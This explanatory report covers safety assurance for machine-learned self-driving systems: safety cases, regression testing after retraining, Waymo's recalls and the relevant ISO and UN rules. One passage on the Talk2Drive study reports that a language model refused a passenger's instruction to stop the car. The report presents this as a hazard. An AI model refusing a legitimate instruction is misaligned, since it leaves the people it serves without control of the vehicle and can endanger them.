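Assurance 2.0, which the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, tightens the argument itself. As *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains, it makes defeaters part of the diagram, and developers have to answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. It also limits each step of an argument to one of five kinds:

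- making an abstract claim more concrete;
- substituting an equivalent or more useful claim;
- splitting a claim into parts;
- calculating;
- bringing in evidence.

A step can also have a side claim that justifies it. In the invented case, splitting Goal 1 by weather and time of day needs a side claim that no other condition matters. That claim would be false if the detector's performance also depended on what pedestrians are carrying. GSN lets an engineer record such a justification, but Assurance 2.0 treats it as a claim that someone has to support.

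Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. This is probably unattainable for a car in open traffic, because new kinds of road user keep appearing. The aim is still a good reason to search for defeaters (reasons the judgement might be wrong) as well as supporting evidence.

### End-to-end models have no parts to hang claims on

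AMLAS suits a detector because engineers can describe the detector's task separately from the rest of driving. An end-to-end driving model has no separate detector, so its requirements at the scoping stage are those of the whole ADS. If the model doesn't output pedestrians' locations, "find 85% of pedestrians" cannot be a requirement, and verification can test only whether the path was acceptable. If the car passes too close to a cyclist, the developer may not know whether the model failed to detect the cyclist, predicted a turn, or had learned to leave small gaps.

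Guan and colleagues describe another problem with training everything together. A model may match recorded human driving well while relying on the car's own motion or its route and making little use of the cameras. Many recent models do retain intermediate outputs, such as a map of occupied space, and developers can attach claims to these. But a correct map doesn't guarantee a safe path, since the model may mark the cyclist on the map and still steer too close. The other options are to attach claims to a separate monitor, to the vehicle's behaviour in each kind of scenario, or to the way the company developed the model.

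*A Scalable Framework* bases its safety case mainly on the development process. Its 2025 case study covers AV2.0, an end-to-end system from the British company Wayve, and one of Wayve's safety engineers took part. The researchers split the top claim into requirements, testing and post-release work, then divide these into 15 stages. For each stage, they ask whether the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation are suitable and how this was checked. This produces at least 150 branches, which they organise in 15 worksheets, three of them published.

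The worksheets show that a team can organise a case for a system whose parts are not specified, but they contain little about how the car drives. For example, the test manager's résumé is evidence that suitable people planned the tests, and a report on the manager's qualifications supports the résumé. None of the three worksheets includes a driving result or a defeater, although defeaters are the main addition of Assurance 2.0. The researchers acknowledge that their qualitative checks are insufficient for complex evidence. They leave measures of confidence and software to draw the diagrams for later.

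In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) make claims about the system's behaviour instead. They studied SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator and can take instructions in ordinary language. They listed nine situations, including intersections, lane changes and reversing, and worked out the consequences of dangerous and safe instructions in each. From this they wrote two reusable GSN patterns, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones, and used both in a partial safety case for SimLingo.

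The patterns give an assessor something specific to test. But whether "reverse" is dangerous depends on whether someone is standing behind the car, so the claim about instructions rests on a claim about perception. The case includes a broad goal that SimLingo processes camera information properly, which is hard to support for an end-to-end model. Yu and colleagues plan to add patterns for ambiguous or malicious instructions, conflicting inputs and uncertainty, and to try the method on other models.

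These two studies contribute more structure than evidence. This is consistent with a 2026 survey by Guan and colleagues, which found that benchmark scores still dominate the public evidence for end-to-end driving. A score can support a narrow claim. Replaying recorded drives can show that a model plans as people did, but not that it recovers from its own mistakes. Recovery can be shown in a simulator with reactive traffic, though that leaves open whether real roads behave like the simulator. The survey covers public research and, as Guan and colleagues note, may under-represent companies' internal safety work.

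### Objections to safety cases

The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The standard example of this confirmation bias is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and they left more than 40% of the hazards open.

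Defenders of safety cases reply that Nimrod's was a bad one, and that defeaters and independent assessors exist to prevent such failures. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases" to change their writers' attitude. The defenders' reply is reasonable, but it depends on people searching properly for defeaters. The Wayve worksheets show that a team can adopt a method built around defeaters and still publish only supporting evidence.

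Another objection is that nobody can say how much confidence a finished case deserves. Suppose an argument has 20 steps and an assessor is 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the conclusion is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If all 20 doubts come from one shared assumption, it may be close to 99%. The 99% is also only the assessor's opinion. Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed proposed methods for such calculations in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They showed that the methods can give implausible results and found little evidence that any would be trustworthy in practice. Supporters of Assurance 2.0 answer that assessors should first check that the argument is logically sound and has no unanswered defeaters, and use probabilities only as a supplement. That seems the better order, though the final decision still depends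 on judgement.

Assessors also need to understand driving, machine learning, statistics and argument, and few people know all four. Borg and colleagues report that even measuring a detector's errors was so unintuitive that their project needed training in it. For instance, after they added the second network, all 13 remaining false detections within 80 metres came from images that did contain a pedestrian. The detector had drawn a box that fitted the person badly, which counts as an error even though braking would have been correct. Defenders of safety cases point out that a written argument lets specialists each examine the part they understand. But someone still has to judge whether the parts fit together, and a small authority can more easily apply a checklist of prescribed methods.

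Evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents is thin. Britain introduced them for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Serious oil and gas leaks later became less common, but equipment and other rules also changed. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017), written for NASA, draws on more than 50 sources and interviews with practitioners. Much of the support it found for the claimed benefits came from experience rather than controlled comparison. Such a comparison would be hard to run because regulators are unlikely to assign safety cases to companies at random.

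### Who has published a safety case

Companies keep most vehicle safety cases private, so outsiders cannot look for defeaters. The companies argue that a full case would reveal trade secrets and weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and that an independent assessor can read it under confidentiality. Confidential assessment protects the company's interests, but the public must trust an assessor whom the company may have chosen and paid.

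Some developers have published part of their reasoning:

- Uber's self-driving unit released a safety case framework in GSN in 2020, two years after the crash in Tempe. It broke the top claim, that the vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads, into claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy.
- Aurora, which took over Uber's unit, published its own version in 2021 with the same five claims. In 2025 it announced that it had completed the case for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston.
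- Waymo described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023), including how it groups hazards and how it judges whether a case is credible.

Outsiders can use these documents to check whether a company has left out a topic, but not to check the test results that support each claim, so they cannot find an error like the missing pairs in SMIRK's scenarios. SMIRK's safety case is far more open and includes the complete argument, the code and 185 gigabytes of labelled images, but its developers warn that nobody should use the system in a real vehicle.

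### The safety case against the four questions

Assessors can readily agree on what a GSN diagram contains but may disagree about whether its argument is convincing. No published study seems to have had several assessors independently judge the same automated-driving safety case, so nobody knows how often they would agree.

A safety case produces a judgement rather than a number, so it is hard to test whether it predicts harm. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was accepted even though it was badly wrong, and the offshore industry's record is only weak evidence that requiring safety cases helps.

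There is no agreed threshold for how strong the argument must be or how many defeaters may remain. UL 4600 lists what assessors should look for but leaves both to their judgement.

Official standards and regulations use the safety case more than neuron coverage, robustness proofs or runtime monitors. UL 4600 is built around it, and the draft UN regulation makes it central to approval. Regulators are therefore adopting a format for safety arguments before there is an agreed way to assess them.

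## Changing a learned system after release

A safety case describes one version of the software, but developers keep changing the software to correct faults, cover more roads or use better data. After each change, they have to decide how much of the evidence they must produce again.

### Tracing the effects of a change

Suppose an engineer corrects how a braking program handles a wheel-speed signal. ISO 26262 requires an impact analysis, so she lists the requirements behind the changed code, the units that use its results, and the tests that cover them. The team reruns those tests and keeps the old results for everything else. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on her being able to tell what the change might affect. Even in ordinary code she may miss something, for example when two programs compete for the same processor time.

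Retraining makes an impact analysis's list of affected parts almost useless. Even after a small addition to the training data, the list has to include the whole detector, a problem the DENSO engineers call "Change Anything Change Everything." Freezing most of the parameters limits what changes inside the network, but the output can still change for any image.

Retraining can change how a learned system behaves even without new data. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers' accuracy typically varied by about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images but by about 2.4 points on pixelated ones. A retrained network with the same average accuracy may therefore handle poor images differently from the one it replaces.

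The effects can also spread beyond the model. Sculley and colleagues (2015), the Google researchers whose phrase the DENSO engineers used, warn in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* about components that correct for another model's errors. Suppose the old detector places pedestrians a metre too close, and the planner adds a metre to the distance to compensate. If retraining removes the error and nobody changes the planner, the car will treat every pedestrian as a metre further away than she is, so the more accurate detector will have made the car more dangerous.

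### Regression testing

A regression is a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work. To find regressions in a model, developers run both versions on the same test cases and compare the results case by case. Here is an invented comparison on 10,000 pedestrians:

| | New version finds | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version found | 9,550 | 150 |
| Old version missed | 250 | 50 |

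An update can raise a system's detection rate from 97% to 98% on a test set of 10,000 people and still miss 150 people whom the old version found. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) call such cases negative flips in *Positive-Congruent Training*. The two rates alone can't show these losses, because they would be the same if the update had found 100 more people and lost none.

In the published results for SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system, adding a second network cut the combined number of misses and false detections by two thirds, from 617 to 206, but increased misses by 20. The detector was unchanged and the second network could only reject its detections, so the detector alone must have found all 20 of the newly missed pedestrians. Retraining a detector usually has effects in both directions, so that it finds some pedestrians it used to miss and misses some it used to find.

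A rule against any negative flips would block almost every update, and some flips mean little. For example, a pedestrian's confidence score may drop from barely above the cut-off to just below it. It matters more who the newly missed people are. If the test set includes 200 people pushing bicycles and 60 of the 150 newly missed people are among them, the updated system no longer detects 30% of that group, even though its average performance has improved. Developers should therefore set the largest acceptable loss for each group before they see the results.

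Developers can also train a new model to avoid negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan and colleagues do this by penalising the new model for departing from the old one, with extra weight on cases the old one got right. This reduces negative flips, but only on cases similar to those in the training data.

### How far old evidence supports a new version

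Suppose an old version drove 10 million miles and had 20 injury crashes, and its replacement has driven 500,000 miles with none. At the old rate, the new version would have had one injury crash on average, and the probability of none is 37%. Even a version three times as dangerous would have a 5% chance of having none. The new miles alone therefore rule out only an injury crash rate about three or more times the old one.

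Counting the miles driven before an update as evidence for the updated system can overstate its reliability, even if the assessor is certain that the new software is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) showed this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One* for assessments that start from the old system's estimated reliability and update it with the new system's test results.

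Developers can reuse lists of hazards, driving scenarios and labelled images after retraining, because these do not depend on the network's parameters. Robustness proofs apply only to the frozen network that the verifier analysed. A monitor that reads a network's internal values needs recalibrating after retraining, because those values change. The lidar checker described earlier has no trained parameters and keeps its guarantee when developers retrain the driving model, provided it takes no input from that model.

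Waymo's 127 million driverless miles cover many software releases. They are good evidence that its releases have been safe on average, but weaker evidence about the current release.

### Waymo's recalls

In the United States, a recall is the legal remedy for a vehicle safety defect, and it may consist of a software update. Manufacturers report recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo's recalls of its ADS, in order of filing, are:

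| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy at the time of the latest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup truck under tow | New software |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | New software and maps |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains | New software |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | New software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded roads | Narrower operating conditions; final fix in development |
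| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway work zones | New software and operating procedures |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Freeway service halted; final fix in development |

Waymo filed another recall in November 2026 over officers directing traffic by hand.

A recall can come long after the fix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo lists 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo had updated every car by 26 December 2024 but decided on a recall only in May 2025, to meet its reporting obligations. It says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no figure.

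Waymo does not identify a learned component as the cause in its filings on gates, school buses, floods and the first work-zone recall. Any of these failures could have come from hand-written rules, learned models or the way the two interact.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed and then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how its automated driving system predicted other road users' intentions. The software already had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and after the release a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off.

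Here, a change to one function caused a regression in another. To catch it in an impact analysis, an engineer would have had to connect a new prediction method with waiting at school buses.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such cases. The company validated a fix and installed it on all cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

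A year later, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

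Both statements can be true. The 12 citations came within 51 days, or about seven a month. At that rate, Waymo would have received about 28 in April, May, September and October of 2026, four months when schools were open. It received none, which is strong evidence of improvement if schools and police enforced the rule as strictly as before. But this doesn't show that the November 2025 correction was enough, because later changes may have caused the improvement. Citations also depend on someone noticing and reporting a violation, so some violations may have gone uncited.

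Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA also wants to find the causes of the later incidents. If these differ from the causes of the earlier ones, the first correction may have worked as designed and still left children at risk.

### Freeway work zones

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The company restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall in June.

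According to the amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the new software recognises work zones better, gives them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made remote staff better able to help. It started installing the software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways nine days later.

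Waymo then reported 11 more entries into closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, dates eight of them between 1 October and 6 November and the other three to 9 November. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain (ODD) to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*. The last three entries came three days later. None of the 11 led to a collision or injury.

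California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". It cited three cars that entered a work zone near Burlingame on 5 November and one that tried to pass police vehicles slowing traffic in San Francisco the next day. The department told CBS News that these incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action for the May events (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The DMV imposed the ban by changing Waymo's deployment permit (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets, but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

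### Confirming that a fix works

If a fault was already rare, its absence for a while after an update is weak evidence that the update worked. The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days, because several cars met the same closures. If such a day comes once a month on average and an update does nothing, there is still a 37% chance that the next month will have none. It takes three months without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. Waymo resumed freeway driving much sooner, so its confidence must have come mostly from other evidence, such as simulation or supervised driving.

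Counting encounters is better than counting days. If the old software entered one in every 200 closures, then 600 varied closures without an entry would show an improvement at the same confidence. Waymo's June filing does not give the number of closures its cars handled correctly before or after the update, and its school-bus filing omits the number of school buses they encountered. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the system improved or just encountered fewer closures and buses.

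Narrowing the ODD is quicker than correcting the software, but the operator must also confirm that the restriction works. Crews can set out cones at short notice, so keeping cars away from closed lanes requires the operator to know where the closures are or the cars to recognise them. A ban on all freeways is much easier to apply because freeways are on the map. Waymo describes using weather controls and map changes to exclude risky conditions in its report on flooded roads, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). These measures depend on accurate forecasts and maps.

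A company's overall crash rate would not reveal a failed fix in any of these cases, because the closed-lane entries and the school-bus passes that led to citations involved no collisions. Waiting for a collision to reveal the failure would put road workers and schoolchildren at risk.

### Rules for approving changes

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to maintain an audited system for managing software updates. They must record which software each vehicle type has, identify other systems that depend on the one they are changing, and assess whether the update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, they need the authority's agreement before release. A vehicle must also restore the old version or enter a safe state if an installation fails.

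These rules prevent a manufacturer from quietly replacing approved software, but they rely on impact analysis that retraining makes difficult. A manufacturer can treat the whole detector as affected, but the regulation sets no limit on how many pedestrians the retrained version may miss that the old one detected. The regulation also does not apply in the United States, where federal law does not require approval before each update and NHTSA acts mainly after a defect appears.

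Fleet monitoring can catch what an impact analysis misses, as it did with the first school-bus event. It works best with a staged release. Suppose a new version wrongly passes one school bus in every 1,000 it meets. It must meet about 3,000 buses to have a 95% chance of making the mistake at least once. A trial fleet of 100 cars, each meeting two buses a day, would need 15 school days. A fleet of 3,000 cars would need half a day, but would wrongly pass about six buses a day until someone noticed and stopped the errors. Regulation No. 185 would add duties to report in-service problems to authorities.

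The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a method designed for learned software in medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and what risks they bring. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan and the results meet the agreed criteria. Any other significant change may need a new review.

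For the pedestrian detector, such a plan might permit retraining on new images but not a new kind of sensor. It might require a hidden test set, a minimum detection rate for each combination of weather and light, and a limit on negative flips among wheelchair users and people with bicycles. The developer would have to accept these limits before testing the new version, which removes the temptation to relax a requirement after a failed test.

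Vehicle regulators should adopt this approach for routine retraining, though a medical image classifier has a narrower task than an ADS. A plan for Waymo's new prediction method would have caught the school-bus fault only if its tests had included waiting at school buses. Staged release and monitoring would still be necessary to catch interactions nobody expected.

### Is there an accepted measure of a safe change?

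Two assessors who compare the same versions on the same cases will count the same number of negative flips. But they may disagree about whether a fix worked on the road, as in the school-bus dispute, because one can count incidents since the update while the other counts citations since March.

Regressions in safety-critical scenarios plausibly predict harm, but little evidence links their number to injuries. Waymo validated its school-bus correction before installing it, yet most of the reported incidents happened afterwards.

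No common threshold exists for how much an update may worsen a system's performance in one situation in return for improvements elsewhere. The FDA decides this device by device, and Regulation No. 156 leaves it open.

Authorities control changes through update rules, recalls and permits. These govern who must assess a change and when, but they do not provide an agreed measure of whether the changed system is safe.

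## What standards and vehicle regulations settle, and what they leave open

The rules for updates belong to a larger body of standards and regulations, much of it new. ISO published a document on AI in road vehicles in December 2024 and one on automated driving in 2025. In June 2026, the United Nations approved two regulations on automated driving systems (ADSs). These texts specify much of what a manufacturer must do and document, but they leave almost every number to the manufacturer.

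### How four ISO documents divide the work

Suppose a robotaxi hits a pedestrian because its detector missed him. The cause of the miss determines which ISO document is most relevant:

| Cause of the miss | Document |
|---|---|
| A faulty memory chip corrupted one of the network's parameters | ISO 26262 |
| Every part worked, but low sun dazzled the camera | ISO 21448 |
| The training images showed too few people in low sun | ISO/PAS 8800 |
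| Nobody had planned how the whole vehicle should cope with low sun | ISO/TS 5083 |

The boundaries overlap, because a lack of training images also means that the function is not good enough. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore builds on both older standards. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it covers AI in the safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for outputs that are not good enough. An August 2024 ISO draft gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance, which only the new document covers. The controller falls outside ISO 21448 because that standard concerns systems that have to understand their surroundings.

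ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the hazard analysis to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. That team determines, for example, that failing to detect a pedestrian could be fatal and how rare such failures must be, and the AI team works from those findings. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of the complete automated driving system, with an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

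A hazard can go unaddressed when responsibility is split between these teams. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver-assistance function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways. The car's perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, and the function switches on. Under ISO 26262, the engineers rated this event 2 for severity and 2 for controllability, and a low exposure rating kept the total below the lowest safety level. The event was therefore rated "QM", which carries no special safety requirements. ISO 21448 has no such exemption for rare situations, so engineers have to evaluate the remaining risk if someone could be hurt and drivers cannot generally prevent it.

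The researchers report that some engineers skip this evaluation because they take a QM rating to mean that a component cannot cause harm. The researchers' example shows how an AI component can go unevaluated, but not how dangerous the result is, because they assumed the remaining risk was too high instead of measuring it.

Engineers who do evaluate the remaining risk can choose among several principles. Abbaspour and colleagues list four under ISO 21448:

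- the new system must be at least as good as the one it replaces;
- its benefits must outweigh its new risks;
- its risk must be as low as reasonably practicable;
- it must add very little to the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die.

Whether a car counts as safe enough can depend on the choice of test. A car twice as safe as a human driver is better than what it replaces, but if an inexpensive sensor would halve the remaining risk, the car fails the test of reasonable practicability until the maker fits one.

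### A provisional document

PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full International Standard when an industry needs guidance urgently. The experts who write it must agree, and the responsible committee approves it by a simple majority, without the longer rounds of national voting that a full standard needs. Companies can use it at once, and their experience informs a later standard. Within six years, ISO must convert a PAS into a standard or withdraw it.

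ISO/PAS 8800 reaches that limit in December 2030, but ISO already lists it as due for revision. ISO/TS 5083 is a Technical Specification, another provisional type of document, used for subjects that are still developing. Neither document is law, but a car maker can write either into a supplier's contract, and an authority can ask why a manufacturer ignored it.

### The AI safety lifecycle

The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 devotes a clause to each part of the work. For the pedestrian detector, the parts might look like this:

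| Part of the lifecycle | Work on the detector | Left to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Plan the work and assign responsibilities | How often to repeat the cycle |
| Assurance argument | Explain why the evidence shows that the detector is safe enough | The balance between figures and reasoning |
| Safety requirements | Turn the vehicle's safety goal into limits on the detector's errors | The metric and the threshold |
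| Architecture | Add protection, such as a second detector of a different kind | Which protection to add |
| Data | Look for ways the images could cause errors, then specify, collect, check and maintain them | The amount and mix of images |
| Verification and validation | Test the detector alone, then in the system, by simulation and on real roads | The methods and when to stop |
| Safety analysis | Trace the errors found in testing to their causes | The analysis technique |
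| Operation | Collect data from the road, re-examine the argument, retrain if necessary | What triggers retraining |
| Tools | Justify trust in the software used for training | How much checking is enough |

The work is iterative. If testing shows that the detector misses people in low sun, the developers may have to collect more images, change the architecture or revisit the requirements. After each change, they have to update the assurance argument, which is a safety case for the AI part of the vehicle.

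ISO says AI has so many uses and changes so fast that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk. The draft therefore offers principles for building an argument specific to each project. It includes a subclause on choosing metrics and thresholds and an annex of typical performance metrics, but the annex is "informative", so its metrics are optional.

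A hypothetical calculation shows how much this leaves to the manufacturer. Suppose one company accepts at most one collision per 10 million km from late pedestrian detection. It estimates that someone steps into the car's path every 1,000 km, or 10,000 times over that distance, so the detector may be late for at most 1 person in 10,000. If the company also expects a separate braking system to prevent 90% of the resulting collisions, the limit rises to 1 in 1,000. A second company accepts the same collision rate but expects someone to step out every 200 km and has no separate braking system, so its limit is 1 in 50,000.

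The two limits differ by a factor of 50, and so does the testing needed to support them. If no detections are late, the first company needs about 3,000 independent encounters for 95% confidence and the second needs about 150,000. Both companies could follow ISO/PAS 8800. Their streets and vehicles may entirely justify the difference, but an assessor can judge that only by checking the encounter rate and the 90%, which are not properties of the detector.

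### Criticisms of the standards in 2026

Pavlitska and colleagues compared nine official documents against their list of five weaknesses of neural networks. Only UL 4600 addresses all five, though they consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning. Their table shows which topics each document raises but not whether it sets limits, so a document could cover every topic without giving an assessor a threshold.

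Some developers want large language models (LLMs), general-purpose models trained on vast amounts of text, to turn a passenger's spoken instructions into commands for the car. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), from the University of York and the car maker Jaguar Land Rover, asked whether existing standards could support a safety case for such a system.

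Researchers tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program that transcribes speech, passes the text to a language model and converts the reply into a driving command. They tried four models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5, on the same 30 spoken commands, ten each for highways, intersections and parking. Some replies took less than 0.1 seconds, but some of the models that are stronger at other tasks took many seconds. One model refused an instruction to stop.

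The refusal relates to what ISO/PAS 8800 calls value alignment, meaning that a system behaves in line with human values and intentions. Makers of general-purpose models train them to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses too readily can be dangerous in a car. Feakins and colleagues found that ISO/PAS 8800 covers value alignment in only a few short sections, which suggest measures such as adversarial testing and specifying the desired values. A car maker using someone else's model usually specifies values by writing instructions into the prompt, and nobody has shown that this is reliable enough for a safety-critical function.

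ISO 21448 already covers functions that are too slow to be safe, so a model that replies too slowly fails the standard rather than revealing a gap in it. Newer or smaller models may also be faster. Feakins and colleagues present their tests as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often.

Their most serious objection is that the lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone responsible for the vehicle can specify the training data, check them and record how the team trained the model. A car maker that buys access to a general-purpose model can do none of this, so it cannot produce the evidence that the data clause requires. It can still choose the model, test it in the car and put a monitor around it. A revised standard could require the evidence from model suppliers or accept stronger testing in its place. ISO says the document covers well-understood kinds of machine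 learning, so the gap is partly deliberate, but car makers have already said they want to use language models.

### Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, approved Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. The two have largely the same content, but Regulation No. 185 is adapted to official approval and GTR No. 26 to self-certification. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

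Reports differ on when "the UN rules" take effect, perhaps because the two texts take effect differently. The six-month objection period means Regulation No. 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. GTR No. 26 needs no such period, but it binds manufacturers only once a country puts it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the global agreement is expected to start that process but can decline all or part of the text if it gives written reasons. In the United States, NHTSA is separately updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027.

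A manufacturer's obligations under both texts come in four parts:

- **Safety management system.** The manufacturer must show that its organisation can manage risk throughout a vehicle's life. Assessors look at its safety policy, its responsibilities, its way of identifying risks, and its training and internal communication.
- **Testing.** The manufacturer combines virtual tests, track tests and driving on real roads. Simulation can cover many scenarios, tracks allow dangerous ones under control, and public roads supply situations that nobody planned.
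- **Safety case.** The manufacturer argues from this evidence that the ADS can safely perform the whole driving task.
- **Monitoring and reporting in service.** After launch, the manufacturer tracks how the vehicles perform and reports safety problems to the authorities.

Most vehicle regulations set tests with measurable results. Under UN Regulation No. 13-H, for example, a car braking from 100 km/h in the basic test must stop within 70 metres, and anyone with a track and measuring equipment can check the result. The rules for automated driving systems (ADS) contain few such tests. An assessor mostly judges whether the manufacturer's argument is convincing and whether its organisation is competent.

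Much therefore depends on how assessors read the rules, and countries are still writing the guidance. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that summarises UN vehicle documents, describes two proposals from July 2026 on safety management. One would replace an expectation that manufacturers actively develop their staff's competence through structured training with an expectation that training plans exist and are maintained. The other would remove the word "effective" from a sentence about communication channels. Such changes would make it easier for two assessors to agree, because a training plan either exists or doesn't, but the finding would be less informative, because a company can have a plan and still have poorly trained staff.

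GlobalAutoRegs lists the guidance among the documents submitted to WP.29's session of 16–20 November 2026. A new implementation workshop, which first met on 15 October, lets authorities compare their interpretations. It has to run until November 2028, which suggests its members do not expect every country to apply the rules in the same way from the start.

The rules will also change. A second phase of work is expected to include at least two rounds of amendments, with drafts by January 2028 and January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The agenda includes end-to-end driving models. Japan has proposed identifying the problems these models raise, such as the difficulty of reproducing a failure or finding its cause after a crash, before deciding whether they need their own requirements. China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the country's national rules build on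 the global draft but add more detailed provisions, according to UNECE.

### The UN working group on AI

Regulation No. 185 covers an ADS whether or not it contains learned components, but it doesn't specify how an authority should examine a company's training of a neural network. In March 2025, Britain and Germany asked WP.29 to set up a working group on this problem. They argued, according to UNECE's *AI* (2025), that manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, while approval authorities and their test organisations lacked "a frame of reference for auditing such development processes".

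The group's founding plan was to review existing standards and research, write a guide to best practice, report back and consider further work. Seven other delegations supported the plan, including China, the European Union and the United States. WP.29 adopted the group's terms of reference in June 2025, according to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2025).

WP.29 revised these terms in March 2026. The new version, given in UNECE's *AI informal group* (2026), replaces the guide to best practice with a "reference document including guiding questions and answers". This is a weaker goal, since a guide to best practice can show an auditor what good work looks like, while a list of questions may help her ask about the training data without showing her which answers are good enough. The European Commission's representative asked whether the group needed more time rather than new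 terms. Sweden supported the change but pointed out that authorities would eventually need to know how to assess AI.

The group had plenty of material but struggled to turn it into an agreed text. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Discussion Topic* (2026) lists 66 papers for the year by early June, including one from Germany on the challenges AI poses for type approval. In June the group limited the draft's examples to driving functions, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but it still had not finished. The group asked for an extension to June 2027 in UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026), and WP.29 granted another year.

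A July proposal then recommended reorganising the draft by theme and moving the list of practices for each risk to an annex. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the version for the September meeting takes its practices from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and the UN rules on cybersecurity and software updates. An authority looking there for an acceptable detection rate would therefore end up consulting the ISO documents, which leave the rate to the manufacturer.

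The group scheduled further meetings for 24–25 November 2026 and for January 2027. Working documents are due 12 weeks before a WP.29 session, so the group has until about the end of March to finish. The document will not be binding. According to a summary of the group's aims on GlobalAutoRegs, it should support later decisions on regulation without pre-empting them.

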